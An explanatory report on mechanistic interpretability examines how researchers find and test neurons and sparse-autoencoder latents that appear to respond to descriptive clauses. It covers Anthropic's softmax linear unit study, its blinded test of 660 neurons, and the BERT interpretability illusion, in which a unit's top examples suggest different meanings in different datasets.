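# Clause-level features in the middle layers of language models: how they are found and tested

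## What it means for a neuron to respond to a clause

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks whose behavior depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, so a finished model comes with no explanation of what its parts do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what each part does.

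To find out what a neuron in a language model responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record how active the neuron is on each token, and look for what the passages where it was most active have in common. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents. A clause-level feature tracks what a clause describes, such as a sound, someone's clothing, a piece of music, or the words on a sign, rather than one word in the clause or the topic of the whole passage. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives "any clause that describes music" as an example of what the middle layers of the models it studied seemed to represent.

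There is little direct evidence about clauses of this kind. Most of the experiments that help explain them were on related cases, such as neurons that respond to British spelling or computer code, or learned features that appear to respond to reasoning.

### Inside a transformer block

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Every later layer adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each token position has its own stream.

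A block contains two layers. The first, the attention layer, is the only place where information moves between positions. At a given position, each of its several heads assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted mixture of what their streams contain, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then processes each position separately. After the last block, a matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

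Neurons are inside the MLP layer. Leaving aside some normalization and constant terms, a single neuron adds this to the stream:

$$w_{\text{out}} \times \text{Act}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot r)$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream at one position, after attention has written to it, and $w_{\text{in}}$ is a list of learned weights of the same length as $r$. The dot product $w_{\text{in}} \cdot r$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The sum is large if $r$ points in the direction of $w_{\text{in}}$, near zero if the two are unrelated, and negative if they point opposite ways. Act is a fixed nonlinear function. The simplest common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of Act is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when that number is high. $w_{\text{out}}$ is a second list of learned weights, which the neuron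 adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole MLP layer as a sum of these terms, one per neuron. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. (Llama, Gemma and other recent models use a gated variant with a second input vector, the subject of *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025).)

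### Why single neurons might mean something, and why they often don't

A neuron is one coordinate in a long list of numbers, and there is generally no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. This is especially true in the residual stream, because every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. One could rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust the matrices to compensate, and the model would behave identically even though every number in the stream had changed.

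This trick fails inside the MLP layer because Act works on each coordinate separately. If two neurons have values (1, −1), a ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of coordinates matters. Researchers say that MLP activations, unlike the residual stream, have a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

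In large models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary, as the theory holds. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained models with a random rotation between the stream and the layers. The models performed essentially as well as before, and the heavy tails disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight individually. *S2D* (2026) lists later results that point the same way. The outliers therefore look like a side effect of training and are a poor reason to look for meanings in the stream's coordinates.

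Even in an MLP layer, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues mention a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while those that respond to a single property are called monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to argue that when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

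Overlap does little harm when features are rare. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbors, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

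A neuron that activates strongly on descriptions of coats may also activate, more weakly, on unrelated text. The model may also represent clothing without any dedicated neuron, along a direction that spans many neurons. To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and has its own activation on every token. This report uses "unit" to mean either a neuron or a latent.

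### How one position can reflect a whole clause

A neuron's only input is $r$, the residual stream at a single position. The neuron can still respond to a nine-word clause because attention has already copied information about the earlier words into $r$.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, traced how earlier text affects neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Six of that layer's attention heads spread their attention widely over the preceding text, and their combined output is close to a simple sum with one contribution from each earlier token. Neurons in the same block receive that sum. For one of them, "favour", "BBC" and "whilst" push the input up and "favor", "gotten" and "baseball" push it down, so the neuron separates Commonwealth from American English. To isolate the effect of context, Gibson put the word "the"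 at each position being measured, so any difference had to come from earlier text. Over 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between the simple sum and the heads' true contribution was 0.95.

These neurons, like others that respond to astronomy, religion or code, track properties of whole passages rather than clauses. Clause-level neurons work by the same general mechanism, but heads that average over a wide window would mix a clause with the surrounding text, so these neurons presumably also depend on more selective heads.

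In a left-to-right model, a neuron's activation at each position can depend only on the current and earlier words, because attention does not reach later ones. The example below shows invented activations for a hypothetical neuron that responds to clauses about clothing, on the sentence "She wore a long grey coat with brass buttons."

| Token | Invented activation | Evidence available at this position |
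|---|---|---|
| She | 0.0 | A pronoun, nothing about clothing |
| wore | 1.2 | A verb that often precedes a garment, but also "a smile" |
| a | 1.0 | The same evidence, carried forward by attention |
| long | 1.5 | An adjective that suits a coat or a dress |
| grey | 1.9 | A color; a garment is now very likely |
| coat | 4.3 | The garment itself |
| with | 3.2 | "wore" and "coat", through attention |
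| brass | 3.5 | A material, probably of some part of the coat |
| buttons | 4.4 | A detail of the coat |

The activation of 3.2 in the "with" row has to come from context, because the word has nothing to do with clothing. "Brass" is similar, since it would suggest a trumpet or a doorknob after a different beginning.

The first five numbers would be the same if the sentence had been "She wore a long grey frown". Readers who see the finished sentence with its active tokens highlighted can easily forget this and attribute to "wore" a meaning that was not settled until "coat".

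The activity can also continue after the clause ends. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that after an SAE latent activates, the residual stream stays partly aligned with that latent's direction over the following tokens. How long this lasts varies a great deal. When they trained an SAE to learn a separate duration for each latent, most durations were short and a small fraction were long. They did not study descriptive clauses, so it is not known how long the alignment would last for a clothing latent.

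### Four explanations for the same highlighted text

Dataset examples are corpus passages chosen by how strongly they activate a unit, and the "top" examples activate it most. Researchers usually view them with each token shaded by the unit's activation. Suppose a neuron's top examples all have shading over phrases like "a long grey coat with brass buttons". At least four different kinds of unit could produce this pattern.

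A neuron that seems to respond to a clause could be a word detector, which fires on a word such as "coat" and perhaps a few others. Word detectors can be quite sensitive to context and still respond to a particular word. For example, the softmax linear unit study by Elhage and colleagues includes three early-layer neurons that fire on "die", one only in German, one only in Dutch and one only in Afrikaans. Word detectors are also easy to mistake for features that represent something more abstract. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took SAE latents that a standard selection method would label as reasoning features, and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into text without any reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these latents became active.

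Two example sentences in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) show that a word can appear without the meaning it often signals, and the meaning without the word. "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait", which is common when a model reconsiders its reasoning, but the sentence doesn't describe any reconsidering. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes a change of plan without using "wait". Wang and colleagues also sampled 1,000 latents at random from an ordinary SAE. For only 17.2% of them, at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could account for. The figure was 34.8% for an SAE trained on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Neither figure counts clause-level features, but they are a good reason to try the surface explanation first.

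The neuron could instead be a passage-topic detector, active throughout an article about fashion. Gibson's neurons work at this scale, as does the base64 neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model, which stays active through stretches of encoded text. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, contrast passage-level and word-level features using the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy". They expect a feature for plant biology to stay active throughout the sentence, while a feature for plural nouns fires only on words like "plants". Their method sorts latents into these two groups and trains the high-level group to change little from one token to the next. A clause-level feature doesn't fit well in either group, because it has to stay active for longer than one word but switch on and off within a passage.

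A neuron may also predict likely next words. Its activation then matters because $w_{\text{out}}$ raises the logits of particular tokens. Late layers contain clear cases, such as a neuron that fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model spell "stragglers". A neuron that raises the logits of "coat" and "dress" would fire on "long grey", one token before a detector of the word "coat" would fire. Few readers would notice this difference in a paragraph shaded by activation.

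The neuron may instead represent a clause-level feature. In that case, it activates once the words so far establish that the clause describes clothing, whichever words those are, and stops when the text moves on.

The four overlap. A neuron that tracks clothing clauses could also raise the logits of "collar" and "buttons". Top examples can't rule out other roles for a neuron. Elhage and colleagues warned in a caveat added after publication that such examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it activates strongly.

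Better-chosen sentences separate the four detectors. Each sentence below belongs in a passage on the matching topic. It describes something without the usual vocabulary, then uses a familiar word in an unrelated sense. A passage-topic detector should stay active throughout the sentence, while the other three should be active in different places.

| Kind, and passage | Sentence | Clause-level feature | Next-word predictor | Word detector |
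|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, in an essay on noisy neighbors | Through the wall came something like gravel turning in a bucket, the week of the market crash. | "gravel turning in a bucket" | "market" | "crash" |
| Clothing, in a fashion article | The one she tried on fell to her ankles and fastened at the throat, though the shop walls needed another coat of paint. | "fell to her ankles and fastened at the throat" | "another" | "coat" |
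| Music, in a concert review | It began with the left hand alone, slow and very soft, while an usher tied up the programs with a rubber band. | "the left hand alone, slow and very soft" | "rubber" | "band" |
| Written text, in a history of shop signs | The card on the door said BACK AT NOON, but there was no sign of the owner. | "said BACK AT NOON" | "no" | "sign" |

The clothing sentence is deliberately written without naming a garment. A neuron that fires on any of many garment words would look like a clause-level feature on almost any ordinary description of clothes, such as "She wore a long grey coat".

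## Clause neurons in Anthropic's softmax linear unit models

Anthropic's example of a middle-layer concept, "any clause that describes music", comes from an attempt to build language models whose neurons are easier to interpret. Before 2022, Elhage and colleagues had worked hard to understand the MLP layers of ordinary transformers, but had made very little progress on even the first MLP layer of any model. They suspected that the obstacle was superposition, in which a model represents features as overlapping directions. They tried to discourage this overlap during training by replacing the nonlinear function inside each MLP layer, whereas researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for the overlapping directions in a finished model.

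Only a small part of the study concerns descriptive clauses. Its measurements and most of its examples concern other features or neurons in general, but they still help in judging the music example because the same people found it with the same tools.

### An activation function that makes neurons compete

Many transformers of the time used a function called GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

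$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer at one token position. The softmax converts the list into positive shares that add up to 1. Each neuron's output is its input times its share, so a neuron with a large input reduces the output of all the others.

If four neurons have inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), their exponentials add up to about 114.6, since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^1$ is about 2.7. Each 4 gets a share of 0.476 and each 1 gets 0.024. Multiplying inputs by shares gives (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02), which Elhage and colleagues round to (2, 0, 2, 0). Before rounding, the ratio of the larger values to the smaller ones rises from 4 in the inputs to about 80 in the outputs.

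With inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), each neuron gets a quarter of the total softmax weight, so the output is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature can have the same overall strength, measured by vector length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), whether it sits on one neuron or spans four, but SoLU's output is very different in the two cases.

| Inputs to four neurons | Length before | SoLU output | Length after |
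|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) | 1.42 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

A feature on a single neuron keeps most of its strength, especially when the input is large, while a feature that spans several neurons loses most of it. Training should therefore tend to move important features onto single neurons.

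SoLU also penalizes two features for sharing a neuron, because its numerator, $x \cdot e^x$, grows much faster than $x$ does. Suppose a description of music and a description of food each add 2 to the same neuron's input. Either one alone gives a numerator of about 14.8. A passage about a dinner with a live band contains both, so the input is 4 and the numerator is about 218, far more than the sum of the two separate numerators, 29.6. Later layers would have trouble decoding that number.

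Four neurons are only an illustration. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, an input of 4 with every other input at zero would keep only about 1% of its value, because each zero still contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator. An input of 12 would keep about 98%. (In their larger models, which ran across several processors, Elhage and colleagues computed the softmax separately over groups of neurons, so the competition was within each group.)

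### The lost performance, and how LayerNorm recovered it

SoLU by itself seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but it made the models worse. They performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models. This is roughly what one would expect if ordinary models benefit from superposition and SoLU reduces it.

Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of numbers, divides by the standard deviation, and usually applies a learned rescaling. They trained models with this change from 1 to 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. At every size, the SoLU model performed as well as an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. Results on seven sets of downstream tasks were mixed but similar overall, with SoLU apparently better at arithmetic and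 worse at trivia questions. Training slowed by less than 1%.

They added the LayerNorm to keep activations at a sensible scale. Unfortunately, it probably also helped the model by letting superposition back in. LayerNorm discards a vector's overall size and keeps only its pattern. For example, SoLU turns the inputs (4, 4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm, before any learned rescaling, turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). Later layers therefore receive the same vector in both cases, even though someone looking at the SoLU output would find the second pattern more than five times weaker.

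For the same reason, the softmax denominator has no effect on what the finished model does:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^x)$$

One large entry still dominates after LayerNorm because it raises the standard deviation that divides every entry, so some pressure to put features on single neurons remains. But when no entry is large, LayerNorm magnifies the small ones. Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations before LayerNorm, while the rest of the model uses the values after it.

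### What they found in early, middle and late layers

Elhage and colleagues looked for interesting neurons in softmax linear unit (SoLU) models with 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They did not try to search systematically or to compare what they found with ordinary models. They had been unable to find most of what they describe before they trained SoLU models.

Neurons in early layers often reassemble words that the tokenizer has split. One fires on "ing" when the previous token is "Trend", so the model can treat "Trending" as a word. Another responds to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer splits into "Libert" and "arian"; *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) also cites this neuron. Other early neurons separate different uses of one token, such as the character "<" in Python, in chat logs and in HTML. The three neurons for German, Dutch and Afrikaans "die" belong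 to this group. Elhage and colleagues call the process de-tokenization.

Late layers often contained neurons that help turn words back into tokens, which the paper calls re-tokenization. For example, to write "nappies", the model has to produce the tokens "n", "app" and "ies" in turn. One late neuron fires on "n" and makes "app" more likely.

*Softmax Linear Units* reports middle-layer neurons that respond to more abstract properties. The illustrated example fires on numbers, in digits or words, if and only if they count people. It can't be responding just to a particular word, because "forty" might count passengers or lorries.

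In "The ferry carried forty passengers", the number comes before the noun, so the neuron's activation on "forty" has to be the same as in "The ferry carried forty lorries". The description "when and only when" can therefore be exactly right only where the earlier text settles what the number counts, as in "Of the passengers on board, forty". Elsewhere the neuron can at best track how likely the number is to count people. Top dataset examples would tend to hide this difference, since the strongest activations would presumably come from passages where the earlier words made that very likely.

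This is still good evidence that middle-layer neurons can respond to what a word refers to in context, but not of a clause-level feature in the sense of one that stays active through a description. The neuron fires on a number, depending on how that number relates to a noun that may not have appeared yet.

The music example is much closer to a clause-level feature, but there is less evidence for it. Elhage and colleagues mention it in a summary of how the layers are roughly organized, in which early layers build fairly concrete concepts out of tokens, middle layers represent concepts like "any clause that describes music", and late layers turn concepts back into tokens. They call this summary very preliminary. Their figures show activations for the people-counting neuron, the "die" neurons and several others, but not for a neuron that responds to clauses about music.

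Music also appears in the instructions for the paper's quantitative test, as "any phrase relating to music". This differs from the other description, because "a second-hand trombone" relates to music but doesn't describe any. Without the neuron's activations on sentences that fit only one description, we can't tell which description is better, or whether the neuron responds to the clause or to the topic of the passage.

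The training data might also have played a part. These models were trained on a higher ratio of books to web text than GPT-3 was. Novels and memoirs contain many descriptions, so neurons for descriptive clauses may have been more common in these models than in others. Elhage and colleagues did not test this, but they warn that their results might not apply to other transformers.

### Evidence from a neuron's output

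Elhage and colleagues had a second way to check an interpretation of a neuron in their one-layer model. In a model with a single block, a neuron's only effect is its direct contribution to the logits, apart from complications due to LayerNorm. Multiplying $w_{\text{out}}$ by the matrix that produces the logits therefore shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely and by how much.

The neuron for base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, passed this check. The examples that activate it most are base64 strings. Its weights raise the logits of mixed-case tokens that rarely occur in words, and lower those of tokens that form ordinary English words. The effect on the logits doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the examples, so the two would be unlikely to agree if the interpretation were wrong.

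A music neuron in the middle of a 40-layer model is harder to check. It also affects the logits directly, but about twenty later layers read its output from the residual stream and may use it in ways that the direct effect doesn't show. Higher logits for "melody" and "chorus" would support a connection with music, but a neuron that only predicts the next word would raise them too.

### How the layout has held up, and how neurons change with size

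*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) later supported the account of early layers, using causal interventions to find that de-tokenization happens mainly in the early layers of every architecture it examined. But early layers do more than piece words together, since Gibson's neurons for the dialect or subject of a whole passage are in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Abstract-looking features can therefore occur outside the middle layers, so a neuron's position in the middle layers is weak evidence about what it represents.

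Elhage and colleagues also noticed that some neurons seem to split as models get larger. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F), while a larger model had separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters, such as "3". A neuron for tokens that occur in both English and German, but are German in context, also seemed to split into neurons for particular German words, including "die". They had not investigated these patterns in detail.

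If clause neurons split in the same way, "music" might accurately describe a neuron in a small model but be too broad for a larger model, which might have one neuron for descriptions of singing and another for descriptions of orchestras. Someone looking for a single music neuron might judge both to be poor matches, or describe one of them too broadly because its top examples all involved music.

### The blinded test of 660 neurons

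Elhage and colleagues ran a blinded comparison to test whether SoLU made neurons more interpretable. They randomly picked 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), for a total of 600. They added 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, to separate the effects of the two changes.

Some of the authors evaluated each neuron without knowing which model it came from. For a typical neuron, they saw 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with the neuron's activations highlighted in shades of red. They spent one to two minutes looking for a pattern. If a single rule or category could explain at least 80% of the strongest firings, they marked the neuron as interpretable.

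| Model | Ordinary neurons marked interpretable | SoLU neurons marked interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The result for the smaller models is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was about 25 percentage points, based on 240 neurons from the SoLU models and 240 from the baseline models, and the rates were similar across model sizes. The 16-layer model with only the extra LayerNorm fell about halfway between the other two, so SoLU doesn't account for the whole difference.

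The 64-layer result is much less certain. With 60 neurons on each side, 33% and 42% are 20 and 25 neurons, and a difference of five could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize, and the neurons in the 64-layer model did look more sophisticated to them. They also suggest that something about very deep models might weaken the effect of SoLU.

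Their first explanation would matter for clause-level features, because a short inspection could miss the neurons that track a description most closely and favor those that respond to a few obvious words. It is easy to see what twenty passages have in common when they all contain "apple", but it would take more thought if they described music in different words, with the highlighting spread over verbs and adjectives.

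The test could also err in the other direction, because the evaluators saw only snippets in which the neuron fired strongly. A neuron might fire on reviews of classical concerts but not on descriptions of folk songs or jazz. Its top examples would all be about music, so "any phrase relating to music" would explain more than 80% of them. To notice the problem, an evaluator would need to see descriptions of music that left the neuron inactive, and the snippets included these only when they happened to occur near a strong activation.

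The three evaluators disagreed about ordinary neurons. Two marked about 40% of them as interpretable and the third only about 20%, while all three marked close to 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. When they discussed it afterwards, they found that the third evaluator had been less willing to ignore small activations. That suggests a stricter standard might have made SoLU look even better, though Elhage and colleagues are reluctant to conclude much from one person's ratings.

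The evaluators judged randomly chosen neurons, and a neuron for the word "apple" counted as much as one for descriptions of music, so none of these percentages measures how many neurons tracked clauses. The 60% figure also doesn't validate the music example, which came from the informal exploration.

Elhage and colleagues say they are not highly confident in most of their theories about individual neurons. They contrast their work with research on curve detectors in vision models, where other researchers wrote two papers on a handful of neurons and used seven lines of evidence. They also cite a study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed depending on which dataset its top examples came from.

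### What happens at weaker activations

Elhage and colleagues were concerned that the LayerNorm might be magnifying small activations. If so, a neuron that appeared to represent one feature at its highest activations might carry other information at lower ones. So they collected dataset examples across a range of activation levels and compared the values before and after LayerNorm.

One member of Elhage and colleagues' team closely examined a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they specify a part of the body, as in "her left shoulder". He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, examples that had nothing to do with left or right were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. He sorted the examples informally and without blinding, so his expectations could have influenced the result. The team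 thought the effect was striking enough to be real, and they had the same impression from other neurons that seemed interpretable.

The left/right neuron is sensitive to context but tied to two words, so this is evidence about a similar feature, not about descriptive clauses. But the mechanism would apply to any neuron in these models. When nothing in a passage strongly activates any neuron in the layer, all the SoLU outputs are small, and LayerNorm scales them up. A neuron whose activation looked negligible before LayerNorm can then make a real contribution to the residual stream, as part of a pattern across many neurons that represents something else.

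Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU may produce two tiers of features. Upper-tier features line up with single neurons and dominate whenever they are present, while lower-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no upper-tier feature is active. SoLU makes the upper tier easier to study but may make the lower tier harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looks only at the SoLU activations could think they understand everything in the layer while missing features that matter for the model's predictions.

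This means a music neuron's top examples could all be about music even if the neuron also helps represent other things in passages without music. Ablating it might then change the model's predictions on text unrelated to music. Failing to find a neuron for some other kind of description also wouldn't show that the model lacks the feature, because it could be in the lower tier, where hardly any neuron's top examples would reveal it.

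After publication, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about the test. They had hoped that a neuron with consistent top examples would usually be monosemantic at weaker activations too. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to make large activations monosemantic, such as SoLU models. SoLU shrinks weak activations relative to strong ones, so it can make a neuron's top examples more consistent without removing the neuron's other features. A test based on top examples will then overstate how monosemantic SoLU has made the neuron.

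Anthropic's researchers still think consistent top examples are useful, since such examples may mean that the neuron represents one feature more strongly than any others, which makes that feature reasonable to investigate. But they no longer consider the measure a good guide for designing a monosemantic model. In their later work with sparse autoencoders, they examined examples from the full range of activations instead.

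## A BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset

The top examples of a unit, meaning the texts that activate it most strongly, can all fit one description and still be misleading, because they usually come from a single dataset. Another dataset may suggest a different description that fits just as well. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The study used whole sentences rather than descriptive clauses, so it is only indirect evidence about clause-level features, but anyone who identifies a music neuron from its top examples faces the same problem.

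BERT reads a whole sentence at once, and its attention layers can move information in either direction. The tokenizer adds a special token at the start of each sentence, and researchers often use the final vector at that position as a summary of the sentence. This vector has 768 coordinates in the version that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. They call each coordinate a neuron, but these are not MLP neurons. They are more like coordinates of the residual stream, so there is much less reason to expect them to line up with features.

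### Three apparent meanings for one coordinate

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT without training it any further. For each coordinate they examined, they sorted the sentences in a corpus by the coordinate's value and read the ones at the top. They give examples for coordinate 221 from three of the corpora:

| Corpus | Sentences | Top sentences for coordinate 221 |
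|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Report historical events and begin with a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | Describe someone taking an object out of something |

The fourth corpus was a random sample of 203,736 items from Wikipedia.

Any of these patterns would be convincing by itself. The sentences from novels look most like evidence of a clause-level feature, because they describe similar actions in different words. One character pulls a document out of a briefcase, another takes a business card from a pocket, and a third takes a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who had searched only novels would not have seen that questions about songs also gave this coordinate a high value.

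### How often annotators found patterns

To find out whether coordinate 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen coordinate, some were the top ten for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 coordinates), and the rest were ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. They could count any shared property as a pattern, including a phrase or a similar length.

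| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The result for random directions is the most worrying. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to represent anything, yet its top ten sentences had a pattern about as often as those of a single coordinate, and roughly seven of the ten fit the pattern in both cases. A consistent top ten is therefore poor evidence that a coordinate of this vector is special. MLP neurons might do better than random directions because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, but the blinded test of SoLU neurons didn't include random directions for comparison.

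Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate. This average probably comes from only a handful of coordinates, because the 25 sets are a total over all four corpora and seem to count a coordinate once for each corpus in which annotators judged it. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and thought the same thing happened there.

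The annotators may have imagined some of the patterns. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set on average, while two others reported fewer than 0.6.

### How one direction can seem to mean several things

The simplest explanation is that a direction can overlap with several features, and its top examples show only the strongest feature that the corpus contains. Consider an invented unit with this activation:

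$$a = 3c + 2m + w$$

Here $c$ is 1 if a passage gives cooking instructions and 0 if it doesn't. Likewise, $m$ is 1 for descriptions of music and $w$ is 1 for descriptions of weather. For simplicity, no passage contains more than one of these.

| Corpus | Which of the three it contains | Highest activation | What the top examples share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | Cooking, music, weather | 3 | Cooking |
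| Novels | Music, weather | 2 | Music |
| Ships' logs | Weather | 1 | Weather |

The unit is the same in all three rows. In the novels, descriptions of weather also activate it, but they don't reach the top ten if there are at least ten descriptions of music. If there were only four descriptions of music, the top ten would be a mixture, and a reader might decide the unit had no clear meaning.

This can happen without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features whose directions are at right angles to one another can still produce polysemantic neurons if those directions don't line up with the neurons.

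Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation also accounts for the patterns in random directions. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If one sentence is far along some direction, similar sentences probably are too, so the top ten may share a topic even if the direction itself has no meaning. Different corpora also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. The sentences farthest along a given direction will therefore often belong to a different cluster in each corpus.

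They tested the first part of this by comparing the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbors in the whole corpus. The two sets of similarities overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for directions without one (0.026 against 0.010, on a scale from 0 to 1). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both numbers are small, so clusters of similar sentences may not be the full explanation.

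Unusual sentences caused a further problem. One Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates, and a question about songs similar to one by Noel Gallagher was in the top ten for 40. The 1% of Quora sentences that were most distant from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. Questions about songs at the top of a coordinate's list may therefore reflect the Quora dataset more than the coordinate. But leaving out the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences did not remove the illusion.

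Some directions were meaningful in every corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a coordinate's value increased. This was true of 23 to 30% of token–coordinate pairs in any single corpus, and of 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce far fewer than 1.9%, since a random ordering would pass the check about 1.7% of the time in just one corpus. The researchers expect directions of this kind to be hard to identify from top sentences, which usually have other things in common.

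### A music neuron found in one corpus

Suppose a researcher searches a collection of novels and finds that a unit's top twenty passages all describe music. The invented unit above would produce this result, even though cooking instructions activate it more strongly. Checking the description on other novels wouldn't reveal the problem, because they don't contain recipes either. The description "clauses that describe music" would predict the unit's highest activations well in fiction but poorly in a cookbook.

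A narrow corpus can also hide how specific a unit is. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that activates only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A score that takes the inactive pictures into account correctly ranks "pet" above "animal" as a description. Without the last three pictures, both descriptions would fit equally well, and no score could tell them apart. Similarly, if all the music in a corpus is orchestral, testing on that corpus can't show whether a unit responds to music in general or only to orchestras.

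One response is to search the model's training text, which helps because the model learned its features from it. A large enough sample should contain all of them, and a feature that is common in training can't be missing just because someone chose an unusual corpus.

However, a strong feature still hides a weaker one. The general web text in the invented example contains all three features, and its top examples show only cooking. (Elhage and colleagues' later doubts about weak activations in SoLU models are closely related.)

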